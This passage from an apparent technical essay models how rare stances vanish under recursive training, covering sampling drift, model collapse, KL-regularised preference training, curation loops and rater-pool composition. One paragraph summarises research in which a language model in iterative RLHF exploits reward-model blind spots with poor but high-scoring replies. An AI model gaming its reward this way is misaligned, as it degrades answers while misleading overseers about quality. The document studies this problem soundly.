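This calculation assumes that the retained text preserves the old proportions exactly. Riis's appendix covers a less favourable case, in which the retained text is itself chosen at random from a text of C words. The effective size is then C/[α(2 − α)]. (Riis gives half this figure, following the convention for animals with two copies of each gene.) For a text of 1,000 words with a quarter replaced, exact retention gives an effective size of 4,000 and random retention about 2,300. With random retention, partial replacement delays the loss of a word but does not make it less likely, because a word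 that fills k of the C positions eventually disappears with probability 1 − k/C, whatever the value of α.

Riis illustrates the theory with trigram models, which choose each word by counting what followed the previous two words in their training text. After 12 rounds of full replacement, the models retained 47% of the vocabulary of Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction, 45% of Jane Austen's and 41% of Charles Darwin's. When each round replaced only a quarter of the text, they retained 82% to 86%. A smaller share of three-word sequences survived full replacement, 21% for Doyle and 17% each for Austen and Darwin. A model that has lost a sequence falls back on shorter ones, so its prose stays fluent but becomes more generic. If stances behave similarly, a model might stop recommending a live-in carer in the situations where one makes sense well before it stops mentioning live-in carers.

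### The first loss and the last

The formula (1 − p)^M covers one round. For several rounds, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, derive a close approximation for rare variants. The probability that a variant has vanished by round k is about

exp(−Mp × g_k), where g_1 = 1 and each later g is 1 − exp(−g) of the one before

M and p matter here only through their product Mp, the expected number of copies in a sample. g_k falls from 1 in the first round to 0.27 in the sixth and always lies between 1/k and 3/k. The number of rounds a model takes to forget a word therefore grows roughly in proportion to how often the word occurred in the original data. The table applies the formula to a stance with a 1% share.

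| Replies per round (M) | Expected copies | Lost after one round | Lost within six rounds | Heterozygosity left after six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 61% | 87% | 89% |
| 200 | 2 | 13% | 58% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.004% | 7% | 99.4% |
| 10,000 | 100 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 99.9% |

A model with many rare stances will probably lose one of them long before any particular one is likely to go. With 1,000 replies per round, each of the ten rare stances on the father has a 7% chance of vanishing within six rounds, but the chance that at least one of them vanishes is about one half. Benati, Londei and colleagues (2025), in *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes*, give a general formula for this first loss. They approximate the rounds by continuous time, in which a variant has vanished by round k with probability exp(−2Mp/k). Treating the variants as independent,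 they multiply the survival probabilities:

chance that no variant has vanished by round k = product over all variants of [1 − exp(−2Mp_i/k)]

Earlier exact formulas from genetics require considering every possible subset of variants, which is impractical for more than about 30 variants. The average time to the first loss is proportional to the number of samples per round. In a simulation with 100 variants and a million samples per round, the first loss came after 46 rounds on average, as the new formula predicted. A small neural network that Benati and colleagues retrained on its own predictions also matched the formula. The formula is an approximation, though, and is poor for the first few rounds. For a stance that makes up 1% of replies, with 200 replies sampled per round, it gives a 2% chance of loss in one round, but the true chance is 13%.

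Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, study the end of the process, when a single variant is left. They call this total collapse and prove that the expected number of rounds until it happens lies between

1 + H(M − 1)/(1 − 1/s) and 1 + H × M(M − 1)

where H is the initial heterozygosity and s the number of variants. For the eleven-stance model with 200 replies per round, the limits are about 42 and 7,500 rounds. Their simulations suggest that the time grows in proportion to M, not to its square. Either way, total collapse by drift is out of reach for a pipeline with six rounds, although several rare stances could be gone by then.

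### Which examples count

All these results depend on M, and estimates of the danger differ enormously because they measure different things. In *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) calculate that the time to total collapse grows with the number of samples multiplied by the entropy of the original distribution. Since the stock of public text is roughly a quadrillion tokens, they conclude that humanity could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of collapse. That order of magnitude is reasonable for total collapse when the sample is all public text, but it is little help in estimating how long one stance on one question would survive.

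The reason, according to Seddik and colleagues, is that their language model predicts the next token separately for each context (the preceding text). When there are many contexts, each has few samples, so total collapse within a single context can happen fairly quickly even if the whole dataset is huge. By the same reasoning, the relevant M for the question about the father would be the number of training examples that bear on it. The later preference rounds of Nemotron-4 used 300,000 examples. If one in 1,500 concerned the care of elderly parents (an invented proportion), M would be 200, and the second row of the table would give the odds for a 1% stance.

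The right number could also be larger, because networks generalise. A model may learn a broad view of family duty from questions about childcare, inheritance and holidays, and apply it to the father. M would then include all those examples, and the stance would be much less likely to be lost. Near-duplicate examples reduce the effective size, because a hundred rewordings of one reply carry little more information about stances than the reply itself. If a round of training moves the model only part of the way towards its new data, the old weights act like Riis's retained text, and the effective size exceeds M.

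Developers could test whether drift threatens a rare stance by estimating the effective population size from the scatter between repeated runs. If a 1% stance has a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points, the effective size is 200. If the standard deviation is only 0.03 points, the effective size is 100,000 and drift is no threat to the stance. Random differences between training runs would add to the scatter, so developers would also have to repeat the training on identical samples and subtract the variance between those runs.

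### When old data stay in the pool

So far each round has discarded some or all of the earlier text. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, object that this is unrealistic, because model output on the web piles up alongside human text. They compare the two cases in linear regression, where each model in a chain fits a linear relationship to data that its predecessors generated. If new data replace the old, the error after k rounds is k times the error of the first model. If data accumulate, the error is

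first error × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²)

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the first error. Small language models that they trained in both ways showed the same contrast.

Riis's formula explains the difference. Suppose a pool starts with M replies and every round adds M more. The batch added in round j makes up 1/j of the pool, so α is 1/j and the effective population size is Mj², which is 4M in the second round and 100M in the tenth. The total loss of heterozygosity stays below 1.65/M, however many rounds follow. For M = 200 this limit is 0.8%, less than the loss from two rounds of replacement. In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) prove a related limit for the normal distribution. When data accumulate, the expected shortfall in variance never exceeds twice its value in the first round, regardless of how much generated data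 developers add.

Generating more synthetic data each round protects less well than keeping the earlier data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider a case in which every round discards the earlier data but generates a larger synthetic set, of size M, 2M, 3M and so on. The error then grows without limit, but only logarithmically with the number of rounds. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) shows that the sample has to grow faster than linearly with the number of rounds to keep the error bounded. Doubling it every round would be enough.

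Accumulation also protects individual variants. Its counterpart in probability theory is the Pólya urn, from which one draws a ball and returns it with another of the same colour. No colour can disappear, because no ball leaves the urn, and *Vertex-reinforced random walk on arbitrary graphs* gives a short proof that every colour keeps a share above zero in the long run. The final shares are random, though, and *Rate of convergence for traditional Pólya urns* (2019) states the classical result that they follow a Dirichlet distribution, which depends on the starting numbers. A stance that begins with two balls out of 200 has a 26% chance of ending with less than half its original share, and later rounds do nothing to restore it.

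Accumulation also does not help a stance that was missing from the first sample. A stance that appears in 1% of replies has a 13% chance of being missing from a sample of 200. Accumulation fails too if something removes the stance before it reaches the pool. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) analyses a pipeline in which a screening step selects variables before the model is fitted, and finds that accumulation prevents collapse only if the screening reliably keeps the relevant ones.

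Keeping old data helps little if the next model hardly trains on them. In simulations by Seddik and colleagues, training each model on the output of a fixed number of recent predecessors only delayed total collapse. When each model drew its sample at random from the real data and the output of all earlier models, only one run in 100 collapsed within 500 rounds, even with just ten samples per round.

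### The dispute over "model collapse"

Whether accumulation prevents model collapse depends partly on how collapse is defined. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues examined 28 papers and found eight definitions, including any increase in average error, an increase without limit, and the disappearance of rare data. In one experiment, the error of an image generator doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it counted any increase in error as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who counted only unlimited growth, cited the same result as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse.

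The theorems about accumulation mostly concern average error, which can stay low while rare content disappears. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) shows that even average error doesn't, in general, return to its starting level. With a fixed number of samples per round, it eventually rises towards a finite limit. In one experiment by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, a face-image generator trained on accumulated data preserved major differences such as gender but no longer seemed to produce glasses and accessories. Yoon, Hu and colleagues found in *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) that fine-tuned image models declined in quality even with accumulation.

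The two sides disagree less about rare content than their titles suggest. *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026), a position paper about small languages and marginalised groups, warns that models may become narrow rather than produce gibberish. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues reject the forecasts of catastrophe, but they expect models to lose some rare data and say it is unclear how much and how fast. They also note that researchers have not yet connected definitions based on lost variety to assumptions about how data accumulate.

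Their argument about realism concerns pre-training on the web, and preference training often works differently. The developers of GLM-4.5 swapped their original SFT data for the improved model's responses, which is much closer to replacement than to accumulation. Pipelines that keep human-written examples in every round are closer to accumulation. The objection therefore removes most of the concern about drift in pre-training, but how far it applies to preference training depends on what data each developer keeps.

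### What drift can do in six rounds

Laboratories report between two and six rounds per release. Over six rounds of full replacement, a variant has a 50% chance of surviving if each sample contains 2.6 copies of it on average, and a 99% chance at about 17 copies. Drift could therefore plausibly explain the loss of very rare stances on questions that few examples touch. If several releases learn from one another in turn, somewhat more common stances are also at risk. With 1,000 relevant replies per round, the chance of losing a 1% stance rises from 7% over six rounds to about 53% over thirty.

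Drift is a poor explanation for the loss of larger minorities. Answer B, which recommends that the father move in with his daughter, started with a share of 10%. With 200 relevant replies per round, its chance of vanishing from drift within six rounds is below 0.5%. Its share would typically move up or down by about five percentage points, with an expected change of zero.

Because drift has no direction, it should leave the average share of minority stances across many questions roughly unchanged. Suppose a model has a 1% stance on each of a thousand unrelated questions, with 200 relevant replies per question. After six rounds of drift, about 585 of these stances would be gone, but the remaining 415 would have grown to an average share of 2.4%, so the average over all thousand would still be close to 1%. If the average share falls across many questions, chance in sampling cannot be the main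 cause.

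## Mathematical models of loss by selection

Unlike drift, selection by a majority of raters pushes the same way in every round. If most raters prefer the care home, preference training raises the probability of that answer, and it does the same for the majority answer on every other question with a clear majority. Selection can therefore lower the average share of minority stances across many questions. The size of the effect depends on how the votes split, on the penalty β that developers set for diverging from the reference model, and on whether they replace the reference model between rounds.

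### The odds formula

RLHF and DPO both aim at the model that maximises the average reward minus the KL penalty:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

To see why this is the optimum, solve for the score, as in the derivation of DPO, and put the result back into the quantity that training maximises. For any model π, that quantity becomes

β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Training cannot change the first term. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two models agree, so π* is the best possible model.

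Dividing the probability of one answer by that of another removes Z:

π*(B)/π*(A) = [π_ref(B)/π_ref(A)] × exp( (r(B) − r(A))/β )

Training to the optimum therefore multiplies the odds of B relative to A by a factor that depends only on the reward gap and β.

Suppose answer B, in which the father moves in with his daughter, has a 10% share in the reference model and loses to the care home by 60 to 40 in comparisons. Its odds are 1 to 9, and the reward gap that fits the votes is ln(40/60), or −0.405. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds by 2/3 and reduces B's share to 6.9%. With β = 0.1, it multiplies the odds by (2/3)^10, or 0.017, and reduces B's share to 0.19%.

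Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put the same result in terms of votes. If a share p of the raters prefers answer y to its only alternative, the optimum is proportional to

π_ref(y) · p^(1/β)

Reported values of β typically lie between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises each answer's vote share to a power between 10 and 100. If the reference model writes both answers equally often, an 80–20 vote at β = 0.1 produces a model that gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time, and a 52–48 vote produces one that gives it 69% of the time. At β = 0.01, the same 52–48 vote raises that figure to 99.97%.

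These values of β are comparable only if the rewards have the same scale, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. The Bradley-Terry model ties the scale to the votes, but a developer who rescales the rewards afterwards changes how strongly training sharpens the preferences in those votes.

Sharpening can be useful for removing rater error. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree 37% of the time in the preference dataset they trained on, and that much of this is probably random error. If the 40 votes for B were mistakes, raising the votes to a high power would remove them, much as a majority decision would. The same operation would remove a minority's view if those votes came from people with a settled preference for B.

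### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, introduced the term preference collapse for the extreme case in which a model virtually disregards a minority preference. They trace it to the reference model. At β = 1, training does not sharpen the votes, and the share of B among the two answers is

p_ref(B) · p_vote(B) / [ p_ref(A) · p_vote(A) + p_ref(B) · p_vote(B) ]

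If the reference model were neutral between A and B, B would get 40%, the same as its share of supporters. If the reference model gives B only 10%, B gets 6.9%. This calculation already assumes a perfect reward model, so better data on raters would not help. Xiao and colleagues also prove that the bias remains if developers replace the KL divergence with other measures from the same mathematical family.

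The bias can also work against a majority. Suppose 60% of raters prefer B but the reference model produces it only 1% of the time. At β = 1, training raises B to just 1.5%, so it remains rare even though most raters prefer it.

A smaller β weakens the influence of the reference model but amplifies the majority's preference. B, which 60% of raters prefer, gets a share of 37% at β = 0.1 and practically 100% at β = 0.01, where the model almost never gives the care home answer that the other 40% prefer. A β of about 0.08 would give B 60%. The value needed depends on the vote and the starting share, so no single β makes a model match its raters on every question.

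Xiao and colleagues checked how lopsided real reference models are by comparing the probabilities of two random Llama-2-7B replies to each prompt. One reply was usually far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since a reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and shrinks as the reply gets longer. The imbalance between replies is weak evidence about stances, because the probability of a stance is the sum of the probabilities of every reply that takes it, and two stances can be evenly matched even if any two particular replies are not.

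### A property of the objective

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that collapse comes from the training objective itself, rather than from faulty training, such as an optimiser that gets stuck or a model that explores too little. Under common settings, even a model trained perfectly on this objective, with unlimited computing power and high-quality data, would put nearly all its probability on one kind of answer.

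This happens in two situations. The first is when rewards differ and the penalty is weak, so that small differences in reward produce very large odds. With β = 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better answer about 10^43 times as likely as an alternative that was equally likely in the reference model. The second is when rewards are equal. The exponential in the odds formula is then 1, and the answers keep the odds they had in the reference model, whatever the value of β. This is the normal case in mathematics, where every correct solution scores 1. For the father, it means that a perfectly even vote would leave B at 10%, because impartial raters cannot correct an imbalance in the reference model.

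The penalty in these formulas averages over the trained model's replies. Some developers average over the reference model's replies instead, hoping to keep more variety. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this changes the shape of the optimum, but that the optimum can still concentrate on one kind of answer and never makes a rare answer more likely than an equally rewarded common one.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the other half of the objective, the average reward, and treats the KL penalty only as opposing it. This is compatible with the odds formula, under which the optimum approaches the reference model as β grows and the top-scoring answer alone as β shrinks. Xiao and colleagues blame the penalty because they compare the optimum with the raters' votes, and a penalty that ties the model to a lopsided reference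 prevents the two from matching.

These results describe the target of training, which real runs may not reach. Xiao and colleagues note that stopping early reduces the bias, although the target stays the same. The odds formula also applies only to single replies. For a stance, exp(r/β) must be averaged over all the replies that take it, and at a small β the few best-scoring replies dominate that average. Suppose scores within each stance follow a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for care-home replies. At β = 0.1, a standard deviation of 0.58 for replies of type B would be enough to cancel an average disadvantage of 0.405. Whether B survives could then depend more on how well its best replies are written than on how many raters agree with it. The formulas give the direction of selection under their assumptions, but measuring the size of the loss requires experiments on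 trained models.

### Moving and fixed reference models

Repetition matters only if something carries over from one round to the next. Suppose the raters' views stay the same and every round reaches its optimum. If the developers keep the original reference model, the second round has the same optimum as the first and changes nothing. If they replace the reference model with the latest model, the second round multiplies the odds again, and after k rounds

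odds of B = original odds × exp( k · (r(B) − r(A))/β )

Six rounds at a given β have the same effect as one run at a sixth of that β. The table shows how answer B's share changes, starting from 10%.

| Rounds | Fixed reference, β = 1 | Moving reference, β = 1 | Moving reference, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9% | 6.9% | 0.19% |
| 3 | 6.9% | 3.2% | 1 in 1.7 million |
| 6 | 6.9% | 0.97% | 1 in 330 billion |

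If the reference model is updated between rounds, a penalty that looks strict within each round can permit a large change over the whole pipeline. NVIDIA updated the reference this way in the last three preference rounds of Nemotron-4. The reference could also move less visibly, if a later run used as its reference an SFT model trained on an improved model's responses, like the one for GLM-4.5. That run would start from whatever behaviours the earlier selection had left.

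A loss is also easier to reverse with a fixed reference, because the result depends only on the latest rewards. If raters came to judge A and B equal, one more run would return B to 10%. With a moving reference, the same run would leave B at 0.97%. Raising it to 10% at β = 1 would take six rounds in which raters preferred B to A 60% of the time.

The assumption that rewards stay the same often fails, because developers retrain the reward model on comparisons of the latest model's replies. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse this loop as a game in which the language model influences the reward model's future scores. They show that under standard training, which does not account for this influence, the language model exploits the reward model's blind spots by producing poor replies that score highly, and the feedback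 on these replies reinforces the errors. A fixed reference model therefore does not guarantee that repeated training is harmless. Their analysis concerns the quality of replies, but a similar problem could affect stances. Once B is rare, few new comparisons include it, so the reward model has little evidence to correct a score that is too low.

### When users choose the training data

Selection doesn't require a reward model. Some image generators offer several pictures for each prompt, the user picks one to enlarge, and the enlarged pictures end up in public datasets that developers use to train new models. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) describes this loop mathematically. In each round, the model produces K candidates, a user picks one with probability proportional to exp(r), and the next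 model reproduces the distribution of the picks.

If K is very large, one round multiplies the odds by exp(r(B) − r(A)). An RLHF run with β = 1 that starts from the latest model has the same effect, so t rounds of picking are equivalent to one RLHF run with β = 1/t. Selection is weaker with fewer candidates. In one round, answer B would fall from 10% to 8.2% if users chose between two candidates, to 7.5% with four, and to 6.9% with an unlimited number. After six rounds with two candidates, its share would still be 2.9%.

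Ferbach and colleagues prove that if this selection continues indefinitely, only the variants with the highest reward keep any probability, and their proportions relative to one another stay as they were at the start. They also show that the average of exp(r), where r is the reward, rises in every round by at least an amount proportional to the variance of exp(r). Ronald Fisher proved a similar result for natural selection in 1930: average fitness grows at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness. In both cases, selection reduces the variation that further improvement depends on.

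If a share a of the training data in every round comes from a fixed reference source, such as real data, B can never fall below a times its share in that source. With K very large, B would settle at 5.1% for a = 0.25 and at 2.5% for a = 0.10. Ferbach and colleagues give a general limit on the KL divergence from the reference source when a exceeds 1 − 1/K. For two candidates and a = 2/3, this limit is ln 2, or about 0.69, however many rounds follow.

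Developers and users often both select among a model's outputs. In *The Alignment Game*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2025) study a loop in which the developer filters a model's outputs for training and the public then decides which ones to share and keep. If the two have some favourites in common, only those survive. Suppose the developer ranks the care home and the live-in carer joint first, while the public ranks the live-in carer and the daughter's house joint first. The loop would converge on the live-in carer, even though each side liked another stance just as much. If the two have no favourites in common, Falahati and colleagues find that the public's preferences decide which of the developer's favourites survive. This result depends on their assumption that each new model reproduces the developer's selection exactly. If both selections reweighted the data in the same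 way, the stance with the highest combined score would win, which could be neither side's favourite.

They also prove that when the two sides' favourites differ, no loop of this type can simultaneously keep the favourites that only one side holds, give both sides equal influence, and reach a result that does not depend on the starting distribution. The theorem assumes that curated model output eventually far outweighs the original data, so it does not apply to a pipeline that adds a constant share of real data in every round.

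### Raters who disagree

Ferbach and colleagues give every user the same reward function, which rules out minority preferences by assumption. In *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) add random variation to the utility people assign to a candidate. Without reference data, the loop converges on the variants with the highest average exp(utility). For variation that differs between variants, the kind that matters for contested questions, they prove this only for an unlimited number of candidates.

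Because the loop averages exp(utility) across raters, a strong preference held by a few can outweigh a weaker preference held by most. Suppose everyone gives the care home an exp(utility) of 1, while nine people in ten give B 0.5 and the tenth gives it 10. The average for B is 1.45, so the loop converges on B although 90% of people like it less. If the tenth person gave B only 5, the average would be 0.95, and B would disappear. Disagreement among raters changes which variant wins, but only one variant survives unless there is an exact tie.

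Their model draws the random variation separately for each candidate, as if a different person had scored each one, so it leaves out users who consistently prefer B. If 40% of users always choose B when it is on offer and the other 60% always choose the care home, then with two candidates B again falls from 10% to 8.2%. With four candidates, at least one B appears in 34% of the sets, and B rises to 13.8%. A rare stance grows in such a loop if the share of users who always choose it, multiplied by K, is greater than one. If that share were 10%, the stance would need more than ten candidates per set to grow. A similar effect occurs in species that live in several habitats, where an allele can persist because it does well in one of them. Developers lose this protection when they let a reward model choose, because it gives each reply a single score on behalf of everyone.

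Zhao and colleagues also examine how far reference data stabilise the loop. Without such data, an arbitrarily small change in the rewards can completely change the final result when two variants are almost tied. This result applies more to the distant future than to a real pipeline. If the vote were 50.1 to 49.9 and both variants started at 50%, the winner would need about 1,150 rounds at β = 1 to reach 99%.

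With reference data and a limited number of candidates, K, convergence to a single result has been proved only for reference shares above 1 − 1/K. This means more than half of the data for two candidates, three quarters for four and 90% for ten. Nobody has settled what happens below these thresholds. The thresholds may reflect the method of proof more than the behaviour of the loop, because with unlimited candidates any positive share is enough, provided the reference source includes the top-ranked variant and no utility is vanishingly small.

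### Tastes that follow the model

People who read a model's answers every day may come to like what they read. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) includes this effect in its model of the training loop. It represents each variant as a list of features and users' tastes as a direction in the same space, so a variant gets a high reward if its features match current tastes. After every round, tastes shift slightly towards the average features of the new model's output.

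With fixed tastes, the variants with the highest reward win from any starting share above zero. With shifting tastes and no reference data, any variant can become the permanent winner, and an early lead can decide which one does. Wei and colleagues call this "winner lock-in". Their theorem requires a large lead and does not establish that a narrow one is enough. To illustrate, assume that the stances on the father have no features in common and that users choose from many candidates with moderately sharp preferences. The theorem would then apply to a stance that already had more than 87.5% of the output and whose features were close to current tastes. The care home stance, at 90%, could qualify. If it did, all other stances together would be guaranteed to shrink from 10% to below 1% within six rounds.

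If the share of reference data is large enough, every starting point leads to the same result. The proof requires this share to exceed five sixths even if users barely discriminate between candidates, and 99.7% if they prefer the best possible match to the worst by 88 to 12. Wei and colleagues describe their constants as worst-case values, and in their image experiments 90% was enough to bring two different starting points to a similar result.

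### From rare to absent

One can object that selection never eliminates anything. The factor exp(r/β) is always positive, so every reply the reference model could write keeps some probability at the optimum. On this view, a KL penalty would ensure that later developers could always recover a stance that had become unpopular.

The premise is correct, but a positive probability can be too small to matter. At β = 0.01, one run would leave answer B with a probability of about one in 4 × 10^18. At β = 0.1, B would keep a probability of 0.19%, but a user who asked a hundred times would still have an 83% chance of never seeing it.

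In a pipeline with several rounds, finite sampling can then eliminate a stance that selection has made rare. If the next model is trained on 200 relevant replies, a stance with a 10% share is practically certain to be among them, but one with a 0.19% share has a 68% probability of being absent. That probability falls to 15% with 1,000 replies and is negligible with 10,000.

Gentler selection leads to the same result more slowly. Suppose β is 1, the reference model is updated each round, and each of six rounds passes on 200 relevant replies. Drift alone would have a less than 0.5% chance of eliminating answer B, and selection alone would reduce B's share of replies to 0.97%. With both, the chance that B disappears by the sixth round is more than a third, because each round of selection leaves fewer copies of B and makes the next sample more likely to miss it.

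Some pipelines do protect B from being lost. If developers store the original reference model and start every round from it, B remains in that model whatever happens to later ones. A network may also assign some probability to a stance that was absent from its latest sample, as Gilestro's small networks did. The penalty term provides neither protection in a chain of models that each learn only from the previous model's output.

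### Selection compared with drift

Geneticists compare selection with drift by multiplying the effective population size by the strength of selection. Under constant selection, the log-odds between two alleles change by a fixed amount, s, each generation. In training with a moving reference, the corresponding change per round is the reward gap divided by β. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* reports that, under idealised learning, the log-probability ratio between two outcomes also changes linearly within a single run.

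In one round, weak selection of strength s lowers a share p by about s · p(1 − p), while chance (drift) typically moves it up or down by √(p(1 − p)/n_e), where n_e is the effective population size. Selection takes about 1/s rounds to change the odds substantially, and drift takes about n_e rounds. Selection therefore dominates in the long run if n_e · s is well above 1, and drift dominates if it is well below 1.

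A standard formula from population genetics, due to Motoo Kimura, shows how sharp this boundary is. The chance that a disfavoured variant nevertheless takes over completely is approximately

(exp(2 · n_e · s · p) − 1) / (exp(2 · n_e · s) − 1)

Under drift alone, a variant with a 10% share has a 10% chance of eventually replacing all the others. If selection acts against the variant, that chance falls to 9.1% when n_e · s is 0.1, 3.5% when it is 1, and about one in 76 million when it is 10, where n_e is the effective population size and s is the variant's selective disadvantage.

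In most real disagreements, selection would be much stronger than drift. With an effective size of 200 and β = 1, the product reaches 1 at a vote of only 50.1 to 49.9. A 60–40 vote gives a product of 81, or 811 at β = 0.1.

This criterion applies to the long run, but a release goes through only a few rounds. Over k rounds, the effect of selection grows in proportion to k and the typical effect of chance in proportion to √k, so drift matters more in a short series than the product suggests. The table gives the approximate vote at which the two effects are equal after six rounds with a moving reference.

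| Starting share | Effective size | Vote at β = 1 | Vote at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 52.4 to 47.6 | 50.2 to 49.8 |
| 1% | 200 | 57.2 to 42.8 | 50.7 to 49.3 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 50.3 to 49.7 | 50.03 to 49.97 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 51.0 to 49.0 | 50.1 to 49.9 |

At the values of β that Slocum and colleagues describe as typical, selection would outweigh drift in all four cases, even with a majority of only 51%. Drift would remain stronger mainly where the reward model hardly distinguishes between two stances, or where the penalty for unpopularity is mild and the sample is very small. For example, at β = 1, drift would be stronger for a stance with a 1% share and 200 relevant replies per round if it loses by 55 to 45, but not if it loses by 60 to 40.

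## Evidence from raters, preference data and reward models

How strongly training selects against a minority stance depends on how raters vote, so who the raters are and how developers combine their votes affect which stances survive. Researchers can use data on raters and reward models to learn which preferences are available for training, but they have to train a language model to learn how it behaves afterwards.

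### Raters as founders

The people who rate replies limit which preferences a reward model can learn from, much as the few birds that found an island population limit which alleles their descendants can inherit. A reward model trained on the raters' votes may label millions of replies over several rounds, but those labels add no new human votes. Reweighting the raters, by lottery or by any other rule, does not help preserve a minority view if none of them held it.

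If a group is missing from the rater pool, the reward model learns to score answers that only that group prefers lower. Suppose 10% of people would have the father move in with his daughter (answer B) rather than into a care home, but the pool happens to include none of them. B then loses every comparison with the care home, and the larger the reward gap, the better the Bradley-Terry model fits these votes. Training therefore selects against B because of who happened to be recruited, and does so in every round that relies on the same raters.

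Early rater pools were small. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on the judgements of about 40 contractors. If 1% of people hold a view, a random sample of 40 has a 67% chance of including none of them. The table gives this probability for three public datasets, using rater counts from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025).

| Dataset | Raters | Comparisons | Chance that a 1% view is missing |
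|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's early helpfulness and harmlessness data | 115 | 169,352 | 31% |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | less than 1 in a million |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | practically 0 |

Raters are not recruited at random, and a larger pool with the same bias has the same gaps. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, but all of them spoke English, and the sample leaned towards white, Western and educated participants. Community Alignment, which Zhang and colleagues collected, covers the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and two thirds of its comparisons are not in English.

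Any single prompt has far fewer raters than the dataset as a whole. In PRISM and the Anthropic data, only one person rated each prompt. Community Alignment has 2,582 prompts with at least ten raters, but even ten randomly chosen raters have a 35% chance of including nobody from a minority that makes up 10% of the population.

Raters also cannot choose answers they are not shown. Zhang and colleagues gave everyday prompts to 21 models and sampled four replies per prompt, the usual maximum when developers collect preferences. On average, only 15% of these sets included a reply that expressed traditional values, and 30% included one that emphasised economic and physical security. Yet in their survey of 15,000 people, a substantial share in each of five countries preferred such replies. The models could write these replies when a prompt asked for four with diverse values, but by default they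 rarely did. With ordinary sampling, the chosen and rejected answers will therefore often express much the same values.

### The effective number of raters

A count of raters overstates the size of the pool if a few of them do most of the work. If rater i supplies n_i labels, the effective number of raters is

(Σ n_i)² / Σ n_i²

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate five replies each. Because everyone contributed equally, the effective number of raters, (1,095 × 5)² / (1,095 × 5²), is also 1,095.

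Unequal contributions can sharply reduce the effective number of raters. If 15 of Anthropic's 115 raters had supplied 80% of the labels (an invented proportion), the effective number would be 23. The share of labels from supporters of a view held by 10% of people would then typically differ from 10% by six percentage points, instead of three with equal contributions. For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues report a median of 67 comparisons per person and a maximum of 249 conversations, each with two to four comparisons. Given these figures, the effective number could be anywhere between about 430 and 3,600.

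A single AI judge, such as the reward model behind Nemotron-4's later preference rounds, counts as one effective rater, even though many people may have influenced it. Its biases affect all its labels alike, so collecting more labels does not average out those biases.

### What pooling does to votes

Developers usually pool everyone's comparisons and fit one reward model to them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the resulting model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. The proof assumes that the compared pairs are sampled uniformly at random from all pairs.

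Suppose 60% of raters rank the care home first, a live-in carer second and the daughter's house third. The other 40% rank the live-in carer first, the daughter's house second and the care home third.

| Option | Wins against the care home | Wins against the carer | Wins against the daughter's house | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care home | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Live-in carer | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
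| Daughter's house | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model scores the live-in carer highest, although a majority prefers the care home to either alternative. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of the Borda count, which can fail to select an option that beats every other one head to head. In this case the failure gives the minority its first choice.

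The result also depends on which options the raters see. If the daughter's house is no longer among the candidates, the care home wins the remaining head-to-head contest by 60 to 40. Over several rounds of training, losing one rare stance could therefore reverse which of two others is selected, even if no rater changes their mind.

Pooling preferences also discards how strongly people hold them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their votes makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly improves the advice for the majority but seriously harms the students who need the money. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking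 by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They also note that giving more weight to strong preferences could favour whoever holds the most extreme views.

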